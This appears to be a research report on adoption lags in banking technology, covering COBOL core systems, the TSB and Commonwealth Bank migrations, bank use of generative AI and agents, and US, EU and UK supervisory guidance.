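It is often reported that COBOL handles 95% of cash machine transactions and 80% of in-person transactions, and that 43% of American banking systems are built on it. TechRadar's *The programming language that doesn't want to die* credits all three figures to Reuters. Increment attributes very similar figures to companies that help keep COBOL systems running.

The 95% figure, at least, may be much older. An anonymous contributor to Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) traced it to a 1997 survey by DataPro, a research firm that Gartner bought that year. The survey covered 421 companies, all with mainframes, the large central computers on which most COBOL runs. On this account, the survey found that 95% of the card companies with mainframes used them to process card payments. That would be little evidence about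 companies without mainframes in 1997 and no evidence about cash machines today. The contributor's account is hard to check, and it does not explain the 43%.

Estimates of the total amount of COBOL code are no more reliable. Reuters put it at 220 billion lines in 2017. The Stack reported a later estimate of more than 800 billion. Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, commissioned the survey of 1,104 people behind that estimate. The jump is more likely due to different methods than to a near-quadrupling of the code.

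COBOL is clearly common in large banks' core systems, but none of the popular percentages is a sound measure of how common. Counts from individual banks are more reliable. Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs with 343 million lines in 2012, according to Increment. Accenture's head of banking told Fortune in 2023 that the core systems of the vast majority of major banks rely on COBOL, though Accenture earns money from replacing them. One respondent to a British survey reported in Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago* described core systems from the 1970s.

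### Small banks and their vendors

Most small American banks rent their core from a vendor. The Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* reports that three companies served more than 70% of the banks in a 2022 survey, with Fiserv at 42%, Jack Henry at 21% and FIS at 9%. In the same survey, 61% of banks had been with their provider for more than ten years.

Leaving a core banking vendor early is expensive because the bank pays a fee and may also have to pay to get its own data out. IBAT (2026), an association of Texas community banks, told the OCC that contracts once lasted about three years and that ten years is now not unusual. If contracts end at evenly spread dates, a bank that wants a feature only a rival vendor offers waits an average of five years for a ten-year contract to end, compared with a year and a half for a three-year one.

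This dependence affects the adoption of instant payments. About half of the service providers certified for FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, are core vendors, according to the Kansas City Fed's *The Role of Core Banking Services Providers in Facilitating Instant Payments*. PaymentsJournal's *Small Banks Could Lose Market Share to Fintechs Over Instant Payments* describes banks that could receive instant payments but not send them because they lacked suitable software for their customers.

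Small banks expect the same problem with AI. In its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), the OCC said that the banks it consulted almost unanimously doubted that their vendors would supply the products they needed in time, particularly for AI and digital currencies. The ICBA, the community banks' national association, blames old core systems, conversion costs and the small number of vendors, and denies that its members are unwilling to innovate (*ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC*, Independent Banker). Its members have an interest in that explanation. But some banks also told the OCC that their vendor made it easy to connect outside products, and some acknowledged that longer contracts could bring lower prices.

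Renting can also speed up adoption. In the 1960s and 1970s, it brought computers to banks that could not afford their own. If Fiserv built a useful AI tool into all its cores, two-fifths of American banks could get access to it without replacing their core systems.

### TSB, 2015 to 2018

TSB, a British bank, changed its core system in a single weekend and then could not run the new one properly. It had been part of Lloyds Banking Group until 2014 and still rented its systems from Lloyds, with the right to do so until July 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB onto its own platform, Proteo. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build a British version, and TSB aimed to move to it by the end of 2017.

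The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, describes what went wrong in its *Final Notice* (2022). TSB adopted its master plan in March 2016, when the work was already several months late. The FCA criticised the plan because TSB had not built the timetable up from the tasks in sequence. In September 2017 TSB decided it had to replan. Nine days later, before it had finished the new plan, it announced it would move to the new system in the first quarter of 2018.

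The new plan also fell behind. TSB had planned to run its tests largely one after another, but it ran some at the same time and changed the scope of others to keep to the date. Testing ended only the day before the decision to go ahead. In about February 2018, staff cut back a test of how the online and mobile services would perform with both data centres running together, because the full test might disrupt services already in use. The FCA found that the full test would probably have revealed the fault that later took the online and mobile services offline.

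TSB also knew too little about its supplier. SABIS relied on 85 other companies and had no experience of managing so many British subcontractors. When TSB asked for confirmation that the platform was ready, SABIS sent a letter that partly described what it expected to happen. Most of the confirmations from SABIS's main suppliers listed unfinished tasks.

TSB moved most of its customers' data and services between 20 and 22 April 2018. Online and mobile banking failed, so customers telephoned and soon overloaded the phone system. They then went to branches, where the technology was also failing. Some card payments went wrong, and there were data breaches. TSB could not return to the Lloyds platform, so it had to repair the new one while customers were using it. Service did not return to normal until 10 December.

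After TSB's 2018 IT migration, up to 1.9 million people, more than a third of the bank's customers, could not bank online, some for weeks, according to Lunn (2019), in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*. The bank received 225,492 complaints in the first year and paid £32.7 million in redress. Lunn puts the total cost, including fraud losses, at £330 million. TSB hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and the firm concluded that the platform was "neither stable nor complete", according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*.

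In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks' financial soundness, fined it separately. The FCA's fine was 9% of the £330 million that the failure had already cost, so a bank would have good reason to fear such a failure even if it expected no penalty.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2008 to 2025

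In April 2008, Commonwealth Bank announced a four-year, A$580 million project to replace its core banking system with software from the German company SAP. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that the bank added A$150 million in 2009 to include two subsidiaries, and later raised the budget to A$1.1 billion and extended the project by a year. Even after allowing for the subsidiaries, the cost rose by about half.

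The bank moved customer records and retail accounts first, then business accounts. In 2012, after five years, its chief executive declared the work complete, with all retail and business deposit and transaction accounts on the new platform (iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* (2012)). He said the technology programme had raised productivity, and the bank's costs fell relative to its income, according to Finextra's *CBA reaps the benefits of $1.1 billion technology upgrade programme*. The bank was also cutting costs in other ways, so the new core may not be the only cause. But Banking Day's *IT overhaul working for CBA* reported that the bank had said earlier that the project's expected net benefit was largely unchanged despite the bigger budget.

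Thirteen years later, in September 2025, the bank had to move again, from its ageing version of the SAP software to a newer one that runs in Amazon's cloud (iTnews' *CBA modernises its banking core*). The project took 18 months, according to both CommBank and iTnews, and followed an evaluation that had lasted several years. CommBank says that 54 crews took part in testing and that it held five dress rehearsals instead of the planned three. It also says it was fully offline for only three hours, while organisations of similar size had needed more than 30 for such a switch.

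Like TSB, Commonwealth Bank made its 2025 switch over a weekend, so a sudden changeover can succeed. Other banks reduce the risk by moving customers gradually. The Kansas City Fed describes how Zions, an American regional bank, ran its old and new systems side by side and moved one branch at a time. IBM told Computer Weekly that in a comparable project it had made several trial migrations and reversed them, then opened the new system to project staff, other employees and small groups of customers before the full launch.

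Commonwealth Bank finished replacing its core system in 2012. If that date marks when it became possible to replace a large retail bank's core, 14 years have now passed. Full replacements are still rare, so the time it takes for half of banks to complete one can't yet be measured.

### Why a sensible bank waits

Most of a bank's technology budget is already committed. Baily and Kane cite a 2024 study of 90 American banks, which spent 50–60% of their technology budgets on running existing operations and another 10–15% on mandatory work, leaving 25–35% for discretionary change. At those rates, a bank with a $1 billion budget has $250 million to $350 million a year for discretionary projects. A $1.1 billion core replacement spread over five years would take $220 million of that each year, leaving $30 million to $130 million for all other projects, including AI.

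The return is also uncertain. In a hypothetical example, a new core costs £400 million and saves £60 million a year for 15 years. At an 8% discount rate, the savings are worth about £514 million today. If there is a one-in-five chance of a failure that costs £330 million, as TSB's did, the expected loss from failure is £66 million and the project's expected net value is £48 million. If the new core costs 50% more than planned, the bank can expect to lose about £150 million.

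Waiting can be worth more than replacing the system now or never replacing it. If the bank expects better tools to cut the project's cost to £340 million next year, starting then is worth about £100 million today, twice as much as starting now. As long as banks expect costs to keep falling, progress in AI can give them a reason to delay.

Banks have cheaper ways to modernise than replacing the whole core at once. The Kansas City Fed describes replacing one component at a time, or "wrapping" the old core, which means connecting a newer system to it and offering new products through that system. Wrapping is often less risky, but the bank then pays to maintain two systems. A bank that keeps its old core also has to pay for scarce specialists. Experienced COBOL programmers could earn more than $100 an hour in 2017, though that was still small compared with the cost of a replacement.

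### What AI speeds up

AI models can read old code, describe what it does, translate it into a newer language and write tests for the new code. This could help most with the rules that nobody wrote down. In the wages and rent example, a model could find the lines that set the posting order and state the rule in plain English, so a banker can decide whether to keep it.

IBM argues that translating COBOL code captures "almost none of the actual complexity", because a COBOL program also depends on the mainframe's databases, security controls and other software. IBM sells those mainframes, so a bank's own results would be better evidence. Commonwealth Bank's second move provides some evidence. By 2025 the bank had already moved its core off COBOL and was moving between two versions of the same supplier's software, but the work still took 18 months. Even if a bank used AI to translate all its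 old code overnight, much of that work would remain.

Suppose a replacement takes five years, with two spent on understanding and rewriting code and writing tests, and three on everything else. If AI does the code and testing work ten times faster, the project takes 3.2 years. Speeding up that work further could save at most another 0.2 years.

Several of the slower tasks depend on other people or on the calendar:

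- **Testing at full load.** AI can write the tests, but a bank needs its real data centres and suppliers to run them. TSB's staff cut back a test that they already knew how to do.
- **Data migration.** Software can match records and flag errors. Staff still have to settle what the correct record is when two old systems disagree about a customer.
- **Parallel running.** A bank that runs both systems for three months sees only three month-ends. It can replay last year's transactions through both systems much faster, but a replay may miss problems that arise when live systems exchange data.
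- **Supervision.** TSB had a legal duty to take reasonable care over the risks of outsourcing. Faster coding does not remove the need to check 85 subcontractors, or to show a supervisor that someone has done so.

Better tests and clearer documentation should make an outage less likely, but not less costly. *COBOL* (Panda, 2026) reported in June 2026 that banks and insurers were offering higher salaries to attract human specialists, so demand for them had not disappeared. AI may have done little to replace their work, or banks may have needed experts to check what the models produced.

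AI may prolong the life of old cores. One reason to replace a COBOL system is that few people understand it. If a model helps a bank's staff read and safely change the code, the bank has less need to risk replacing the system. AI agents would then have to work through the old core, with its overnight batches.

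## Generative AI and AI agents in banks, 2022 to 2026

In a worldwide survey in the winter of 2025–26, three-quarters of established financial institutions were at least piloting generative AI, but fewer than a quarter had moved AI agents beyond the pilot stage. In April 2026, American supervisors left both technologies out of their main guidance on models, and people in the industry disagree about whether this frees banks to move faster or gives them a reason to wait.

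### When each task became possible

Generative AI became good enough for different bank tasks in different years, so each task needs its own capability date. For drafting text and searching documents, a reasonable date is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That September, Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant that used GPT-4 to answer questions from the bank's research library. An adviser can check an answer before acting on it, so the assistant is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Help with programming came slightly earlier, in June 2022, when GitHub began selling Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

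By early 2024, AI could answer customers without a member of staff. In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, launched an assistant that could also handle refunds and returns. Klarna said the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. In 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and lowered the quality of its service.

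In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of longer professional work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including financial analysts, financial managers and personal financial advisers. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and others compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In December OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2, and later models have scored higher. These figures cover all 44 occupations, not finance alone. The tasks also came with the files the model needed, whereas an analyst often has to find out which files matter.

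Models did worse at first on questions with a single right answer. The Finance Agent Benchmark, which the testing company Vals AI helped to develop in 2025, has 537 questions about company filings, of the kind a junior analyst might receive. The model has to search the filings, extract the numbers and calculate the answer. OpenAI's o3 did best in the original study, answering 46.8% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $3.79 each. Newer models do considerably better.

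Neither test shows when an agent can safely act alone, because that depends on how often it fails and what a failure costs the bank. Small errors also add up when one agent's output feeds the next. Evident, a company that ranks banks on their use of AI, gives an example in *Agentic AI's generation gap* of ten agents that are each right 85% of the time. Together they get everything right only 20% of the time. For the chain to be right 95% of the time, each agent would have to be right 99.5% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way. A person checking each step could catch many of them, but then the agents would no longer be working alone.

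### What surveys count as adoption

The broadest recent evidence on use comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which is based on a survey of 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 fintechs (young, technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 companies that sell AI to them, and 130 regulators and central banks. Among financial firms, 81% were adopting AI. This includes 41% that were only piloting it, 26% that were scaling it up, and 14% that saw it as transforming their strategy. Among traditional institutions, only 6% saw it as transforming their strategy.

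The 52% of firms reported to have adopted agents include 29% that were still running pilots.

| Use of AI agents | Traditional institutions | Fintechs |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the pilot stage | 23% | 25% |
| Piloting | 24% | 33% |
| Neither | 53% | 42% |

Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves. Those keen on AI were probably more likely to reply, so the results probably overstate the share of firms that use it. But they may understate the share of work that involves AI, because the largest banks do much of the industry's work and have usually adopted new technology early. Only 19 of the 352 financial firms had more than 50,000 employees, and about 37% had 50 or fewer.

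A firm can report using AI while spending very little on it. Of the fintechs that disclosed their annual AI budget, 45% spent less than $10,000, which would buy a year of subscriptions for about 33 people at an assumed price of $25 a month each. A quarter of the traditional institutions also spent less than $10,000, while 31% spent more than $1 million.

Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, give two reasons for doubting banks' claims. The first is that nobody has clearly defined adoption. One bank might count a chatbot that looks up a balance as an agent, while another counts only software that plans its own steps. The second is that banks have no good way to gauge the return on their investment. The Cambridge results support this second point. About 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it hard to measure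 the value of their AI, while 40% of firms reported that AI had increased profits and 43% reported no change.

Bank staff also disagree about adoption. Evident describes one study in which employees below vice-president level were half as convinced as their bosses that their firm was ahead of its rivals on AI. In another, junior bank employees were twice as likely to call agentic AI "not very valuable" to their organisation. Junior staff work more closely with the tools, so their doubts deserve some weight, although they may have more to lose if the tools succeed.

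### Staff access

Giving staff access to a general assistant is the easiest step, because a bank can buy most of what it needs. JPMorgan launched its assistant, LLM Suite, in summer 2024 and, by its own account, had 200,000 users within eight months, over 60% of its roughly 317,000 employees. Goldman Sachs opened its assistant to the whole firm in June 2025, after about 10,000 employees had used it. WatersTechnology's *HSBC gives 31,000 engineers an AI coding assistant* reports a similar step for programmers. HSBC has also signed a multi-year agreement to use the French developer Mistral AI's commercial models across its business.

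Banks can move this quickly because few of them build the underlying models. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal tools on models from outside suppliers. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. Two-thirds of the AI vendors said their customers went from purchase to full integration within six months. Vendors have an interest in making installation sound easy, but 11% said it took more than a year, mostly for insurers or for specialised systems in heavily regulated areas.

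Access figures do not show how often people use a tool or what they use it for. An employee who opens an assistant once a month to shorten an email counts the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

### AI as part of a process

At the next depth, AI is a regular step in the bank's work, such as drafting each reply to a complaint, and a person still approves the result. The Cambridge researchers asked which uses firms had fully deployed and which were still in pilot or development:

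| Use | Pilot or development | Full deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 33% | 42% |
| Data visualisation | 41% | 34% |
| Process automation | 47% | 32% |
| Data and knowledge management | 39% | 30% |
| Fraud detection | 28% | 29% |
| Customer support | 46% | 27% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 28% | 26% |
| Human resources | 34% | 11% |

No use of AI had reached full deployment at half of firms. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including the older machine learning that banks adopted for fraud detection and, more slowly, for lending. Half may be too high a bar for this sample. Large card issuers have used neural networks against fraud since the 1990s, yet only 29% of respondents had fully deployed any AI for it, probably because many of the others have little card fraud to catch. If many respondents also have little need for other uses, adoption of those uses in this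 survey may level off well below 100%, and software development, at 42%, may be closer to its ceiling than it appears.

Banks also find it harder to make AI part of a process than to give staff an assistant, because a process depends on the bank's data. Data quality and availability was the leading obstacle in the survey, named by 49% of traditional institutions and 34% of fintechs. Among the vendors, 46% said their clients' legacy systems were an obstacle. Singh (2026), in *Bankers are asking the wrong questions about artificial intelligence*, argues that these underlying systems hold banks back more than any limit on what AI can do. For example, if the payment record, customer's letters and fee rules needed to answer a complaint are in three systems that cannot exchange data, an employee has to copy them into the assistant, which takes up most of the time saved on writing.

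### Agents that act without approval of each case

Few banks have said publicly that they let agents complete customers' business without a person approving each case. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 British financial firms, 75% already used AI. Of the uses they described, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The fully autonomous share may have grown since, because most firms had not yet tried modern agents when they were surveyed. In the Cambridge survey, 23% of traditional institutions had agents beyond the pilot stage. The share whose agents act without case-by-case approval is probably no higher than that, because the survey defined agents by their ability to plan and use other software, which includes agents that wait for approval.

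BNY, a large American bank that holds securities for other investors, told reporters in 2025 that it had dozens of "digital employees" with their own company logins. But Evident's *Why agentic is so hard* reports that BNY and Capital One keep people in the loop at every step, even when they launch agentic tools. Evident ranks Capital One second and BNY fourteenth among banks for their use of AI, so this caution is not limited to banks that are behind in using AI.

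Executives gave Evident several reasons for holding back on agents. One said the bank's risk team was already fully occupied with stopping people from giving AI too much access to sensitive data or clients' money. Agents would add the risk that criminals could hack them. Another found it hard to work out why an agent had acted as it did, which would be awkward if a regulator asked. A third struggled to connect agents to the bank's mainframes. An AI model that translates old code could ease the mainframe problem but not the other two.

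A bank might keep staff approving a good agent's decisions because the agent's few mistakes can cost more than the staff time saved. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 disputed payments a day and staff spend three minutes approving each decision, or 50 hours in total. If the agent instead closes 950 cases alone and passes on the 50 hardest, which take ten minutes each, staff spend just over eight hours. At $40 an hour, the bank saves about $1,670 a day. But suppose the agent gets 1% of the 950 cases wrong and staff would have caught those mistakes. If each mistake costs $200 to fix, the errors cost $1,900 a day, which is more than the bank saves. If each costs only $20, the errors cost $190, and the bank gains by dropping the approval step.

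The answer therefore depends at least as much on the consequences of a mistake as on the quality of the model. Cao (2026) similarly argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that, besides judging what an agent can do, a bank has to decide how much to delegate, work out what an error would lead to, and establish who can step in.

Approval can also become a formality. The Cambridge researchers warn that AI now writes so much code, so fast, that traditional manual review is increasingly ineffective. Even if a bank requires a programmer to approve every change, most of the code may go unread. Some deployments that look supervised may therefore be close to unsupervised in practice.

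### The American guidance on models

From April 2011, American banks managed model risk under SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that the OCC issued in parallel. The two agencies expected banks to have someone other than a model's developer check that the model worked, and to keep checking it during use. On 17 April 2026 they and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller ones with unusually complex or important models. They also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 instructions on examining credit scoring models (OCC, 2026).

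The new guidance keeps many of the old ideas. The agencies still want "effective challenge", meaning review by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes. They still expect banks to normally validate a model before first using it, and to check products they buy from suppliers. But they let banks match the effort to the risk.

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2's definition of a model would have fitted them poorly in any case. It covers complex methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", such as credit scores, but not text such as a letter to a customer. The older procedure also assumes that a model stays the same for some time. If a bank needs three months to validate a model and its supplier releases a new version every four months, the bank can use each version for only one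 month before the next comes out, unless it keeps using outdated versions.

The agencies still expect each bank's own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. They also announced that they would "in the near future" ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. The bankers' association welcomed the plan, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The request was still only planned in June, according to The Daily Record (2026), and there was no sign of its publication by early December, more than seven months after the announcement.

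Even without a rule, examiners were asking banks how they used AI, both in writing and in person, according to the Daily Record's sources. They were not yet telling banks what to do, the sources said. By October, six people familiar with the matter described a stronger effort to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Banks have also been waiting for new guidance on their dealings with outside suppliers, which matters because most banks rent their AI. On 13 November the agencies gave the public more time to comment on the draft, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

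### The examiners' frameworks

State supervisors acted before the federal agencies. In September 2026 the group that represents them published a guide that lists questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request, and sets tiers for ranking the risk of each use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks are small, so the guide covers much less than 79% of the country's banking business.

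The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term is the US government's new label for AI in general, and would cover even an ordinary program that drafts emails. The OCC took it from an executive order that the Federal Register published in October 2026. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything.

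The framework's central idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, and that the sophistication of the technology matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Its examiners may consider how much authority the bank has given an agent and how closely people oversee it. They are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because a bad credit decision is a credit risk whether a person or a machine makes it.

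The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. Under "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. Under "human on the loop", the agent acts while a person monitors it, with the authority and practical ability to stop it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists consequences, reversibility and volume among the factors that may guide the choice. In the disputed-payments example, a bank could let the agent close small refunds alone, since the bank can recover or absorb a mistaken refund, but require approval before the agent closes a customer's account.

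A bank may also write down what an agent is for, which systems it can reach, which actions it may take and when a person must review or suspend it. Broad permissions count as a security risk, because a criminal who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can do. The framework also covers agents the bank doesn't own, such as one a customer sends to its website.

The framework formally places no new requirements on banks. It is guidance for examiners, worded throughout with "may" and "could", and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. Banks can still use it to predict what examiners will ask. That makes unattended use easier to plan, because the framework explicitly recognises monitoring as an alternative to approving each case.

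### Europe and Britain

The European Union has written binding rules where the United States has left a gap. Its AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. American banks adopted these two uses at very different speeds. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in spring 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. European lenders thus had clearer requirements than American ones, but the timing remained uncertain until close to the original deadline.

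Britain has no AI law of this kind for banks. The FCA applies its existing rules, including firms' duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and the rules that make named senior managers responsible for their part of the firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's separate principles on model risk have been in force since May 2024. A bank that lets an agent close accounts needs no special permission, but a senior manager may have to answer for the result. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI.

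### Freedom to deploy or a reason to wait

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that much of the commentary on SR 26-2 read the exclusion of generative AI as regulators stepping back, and disagrees with that reading. Other signals from the OCC support the commentators' reading. In December 2025 the agency warned that investing too little in new technology could harm a bank's long-term performance, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). In a spring 2026 report, it noted that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions, but also listed unexplained results, privacy, cyberattacks and difficult validation as problems to manage. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) took that report as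 a sign that formal guidance was coming.

The opposite reading is that banks delay because they can't tell which controls will later satisfy supervisors. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes bankers left to work out agentic AI for themselves. It also cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. Even without rules to follow, a bank has to pay if a court finds against it. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of financial firms ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority.

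It is particularly unclear who should answer for harm caused by AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put the main responsibility on the financial institution, but only 18% of institutions did. Institutions most often preferred to decide case by case. If a supplier's model makes an agent send a payment to the wrong person, the bank may expect to share the loss, while its regulator may expect the bank to bear all of it.

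Political pressure also makes the present freedom look temporary. In September 2026, state attorneys general asked Congress to bring agentic AI under federal oversight, the opposite of what the banking agencies had done (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The following month, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the agencies to drop their new limits on supervisory criticism because of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A bank that builds an agent in 2026 may have to show a stricter supervisor in 2029 how it tested the agent. However, Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems run safely. If he is right, a bank that controls its agents as carefully as its other risks has less to fear from the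 lack of rules.

Comparing traditional institutions with fintechs gives a rough test of whether supervision is the main obstacle to deployment. Fintechs generally face lighter supervision, so they should be far ahead if it is. They led in piloting agents, 33% to 24%, but were almost level beyond the pilot stage, 25% to 23%. Traditional institutions were slightly ahead in generative AI. The test is weak because many fintechs are very small and the two groups may mean different things by "agent". The survey also closed three months before SR 26-2 appeared, so it cannot measure the effect of the new guidance.

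The missing rules probably matter least where staff use AI as an assistant, because the person who signs a letter remains responsible for it under long-standing, well-understood rules. The missing rules matter more for unattended agents, but even with clear rules, a bank would still need agents that rarely make expensive mistakes and would have to connect them to its old systems. Regulatory uncertainty therefore looks like one of several causes of the delay for agents, and a weak explanation for delays at the other two depths.

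### The lag so far

The deployment lag depends heavily on depth. The table measures each from the earliest capability date that fits it to the latest available count.

| Depth | Task and capability date | Latest count | Lag to half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have access | Drafting and search, March 2023 | 75% of traditional institutions at least piloting generative AI, winter 2025–26 | Under three years |
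| AI is part of a process | Programming help, June 2022 | 42% of firms fully deployed, winter 2025–26 | Not reached after about three and a half years |
| An agent acts without approval of each case | Customer enquiries, February 2024 | No direct count, probably under 23% of traditional institutions in winter 2025–26 | Not reached after about two years |
| An agent acts without approval of each case | Professional documents, late 2025 | No direct count | Not reached after about one year |

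The lag for access is the hardest of these to interpret, since a pilot may involve only a few employees. One check is JPMorgan, which had more than half of its staff on its assistant about two years after GPT-4 appeared. Most banks have probably taken longer to reach that share, because JPMorgan is among the industry's largest spenders on technology.

Agents have only recently become able to do most tasks unattended, so there is little deployment lag to measure yet. Customer enquiries are the exception, but Klarna's return to hiring suggests that an agent can handle most conversations and still leave a company dissatisfied with the service. The capability may therefore have arrived a year or more after Klarna's agent launched, which would make the lag so far shorter. A better estimate would require surveys to ask how many cases agents complete without approval, which banks could count from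 their own records.

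## The lags side by side

Across the eight cases, the time financial firms took to bring a workable technology to half of its possible use ranged from under three years to 24 years, with a median of about 13. Giving staff a generative AI assistant is one of the fastest changes, while replacing core banking systems is one of the slowest, since few banks have done it.

Most cases have more than one row in the table because parts of the same technology spread at different speeds. The figures in brackets are the years from the capability date to half use, or the years so far if half use has not been reached. A question mark means the date is an estimate or its starting point is open to dispute.

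| Case | Capability date | First use | Half use | Near-complete use | What was counted | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheques: computers in banks | 1956? | 1959 | 1969? (13) | 1980 | Banks with some computerised work | Cost of equipment |
| Cheques: images between banks | 1994 | 2004 | 2007 (13) | 2010 | Cheques cleared by the Federal Reserve | Paying banks' right to the paper |
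| Settlement: book entries between brokers | 1968 | 1968 | By 1971 (3 at most) | Not known | Eligible deliveries between exchange members | Early operating problems |
| Settlement: next-day | 2000? | 2024 | 2024 (24) | 2024 | Standard period for American share trades | No common date |
| Credit scoring | 1958 | 1958 | By 1979? (21 at most) | 1990s? | Largest American banks | Each lender needed its own data and model |
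| Cash machines | 1969? | 1969 | 1983? (14) | 2003–04 | Machines per branch, then share of the 2007 total | Cost, unreliable early machines, branch rules |
| Mortgage scores: first adoption | 1992 | 1994 | 1999–2000 (7 to 8) | 2001, at about 60% | Loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Cost, incompatible systems |
| Mortgage scores: replacement | 2022 | 2026 | Not yet (4 so far) | Not yet | Loans securitised by the two companies | Slow approval, no firm date |
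| Machine learning: card fraud | 1992 | 1992 | By 1999? (7 at most) | Not known | 50 largest American issuers | Little delay |
| Machine learning: loan decisions | 1997? | Not known | Not yet (29 so far?) | Not yet | Lenders | Modest gain, duty to give reasons |
| Core system replacement | 2012? | 2012 | Not yet (14 so far) | Not yet | Banks | Cost and risk of failure |
| AI: staff access | 2023 | 2023 | By early 2026 (under 3) | Not yet | Institutions at least piloting generative AI | Little delay |
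| AI: part of a process | 2022 | Not known | Not by early 2026 (3½) | Not yet | Firms with full deployment in software development | Poor data, old systems |
| AI: agents acting unattended | 2024? | 2024 | Not by early 2026 (2) | Not yet | No direct count | Cost of mistakes |

Other reasonable start or end points would change some of these lags a great deal. The lag for cash machines ends at half use, defined here as the year in which the country had as many machines as branches. Ending it when the number of machines reached half its 2007 level gives 30 years. The settlement lag starts with the industry's plan of 2000, but a consultant had already called next-day settlement feasible in 1971, and starting then would make the lag 53 years. The lag for loan decisions starts with the neural networks that HNC sold for managing existing card accounts. Starting it in 2017, when lenders gained a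 dependable way to explain complex models, cuts the lag so far from 29 years to nine.

Nine rows have reached half use, after 3, 3, 7, 7 to 8, 13, 13, 14, 21 and 24 years, so the median is 13. Five rows have not yet reached half use, and leaving them out could make that figure too low. However, a hazard calculation that counts each of them for as long as it has waited also gives 13. Removing any one of the eight cases leaves the result at 13 or 14. The nine completed lags fall into two groups, with four of eight years or less and five of 13 years or more.

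The delay also comes at different stages. Bank computers took three years to go from SRI's trial to first use and ten more to reach half of banks. Cheque images took ten years to reach the point where banks could exchange them, and three more to reach half of the Federal Reserve's cheques. Next-day settlement took 24 years to arrive, then took effect everywhere on one day. Credit scoring had its first customer at once but took up to 21 years to spread. Most of the delay came before first use when firms needed a law or an agreement, and after it when each firm could act alone but had to pay for its own system. The median lag is five to six years when counted from first use instead of from the capability date.

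### What regulation did

Regulation delayed adoption most clearly where the law let someone block it. Paying banks had a right to the original cheque, which held back image clearing for up to ten years. Baily and Kane mention another obstacle to electronic payment, the risk to the jobs of Federal Reserve employees, who sorted many cheques. That cannot have been decisive, since the Federal Reserve itself asked Congress to change the law in 2001.

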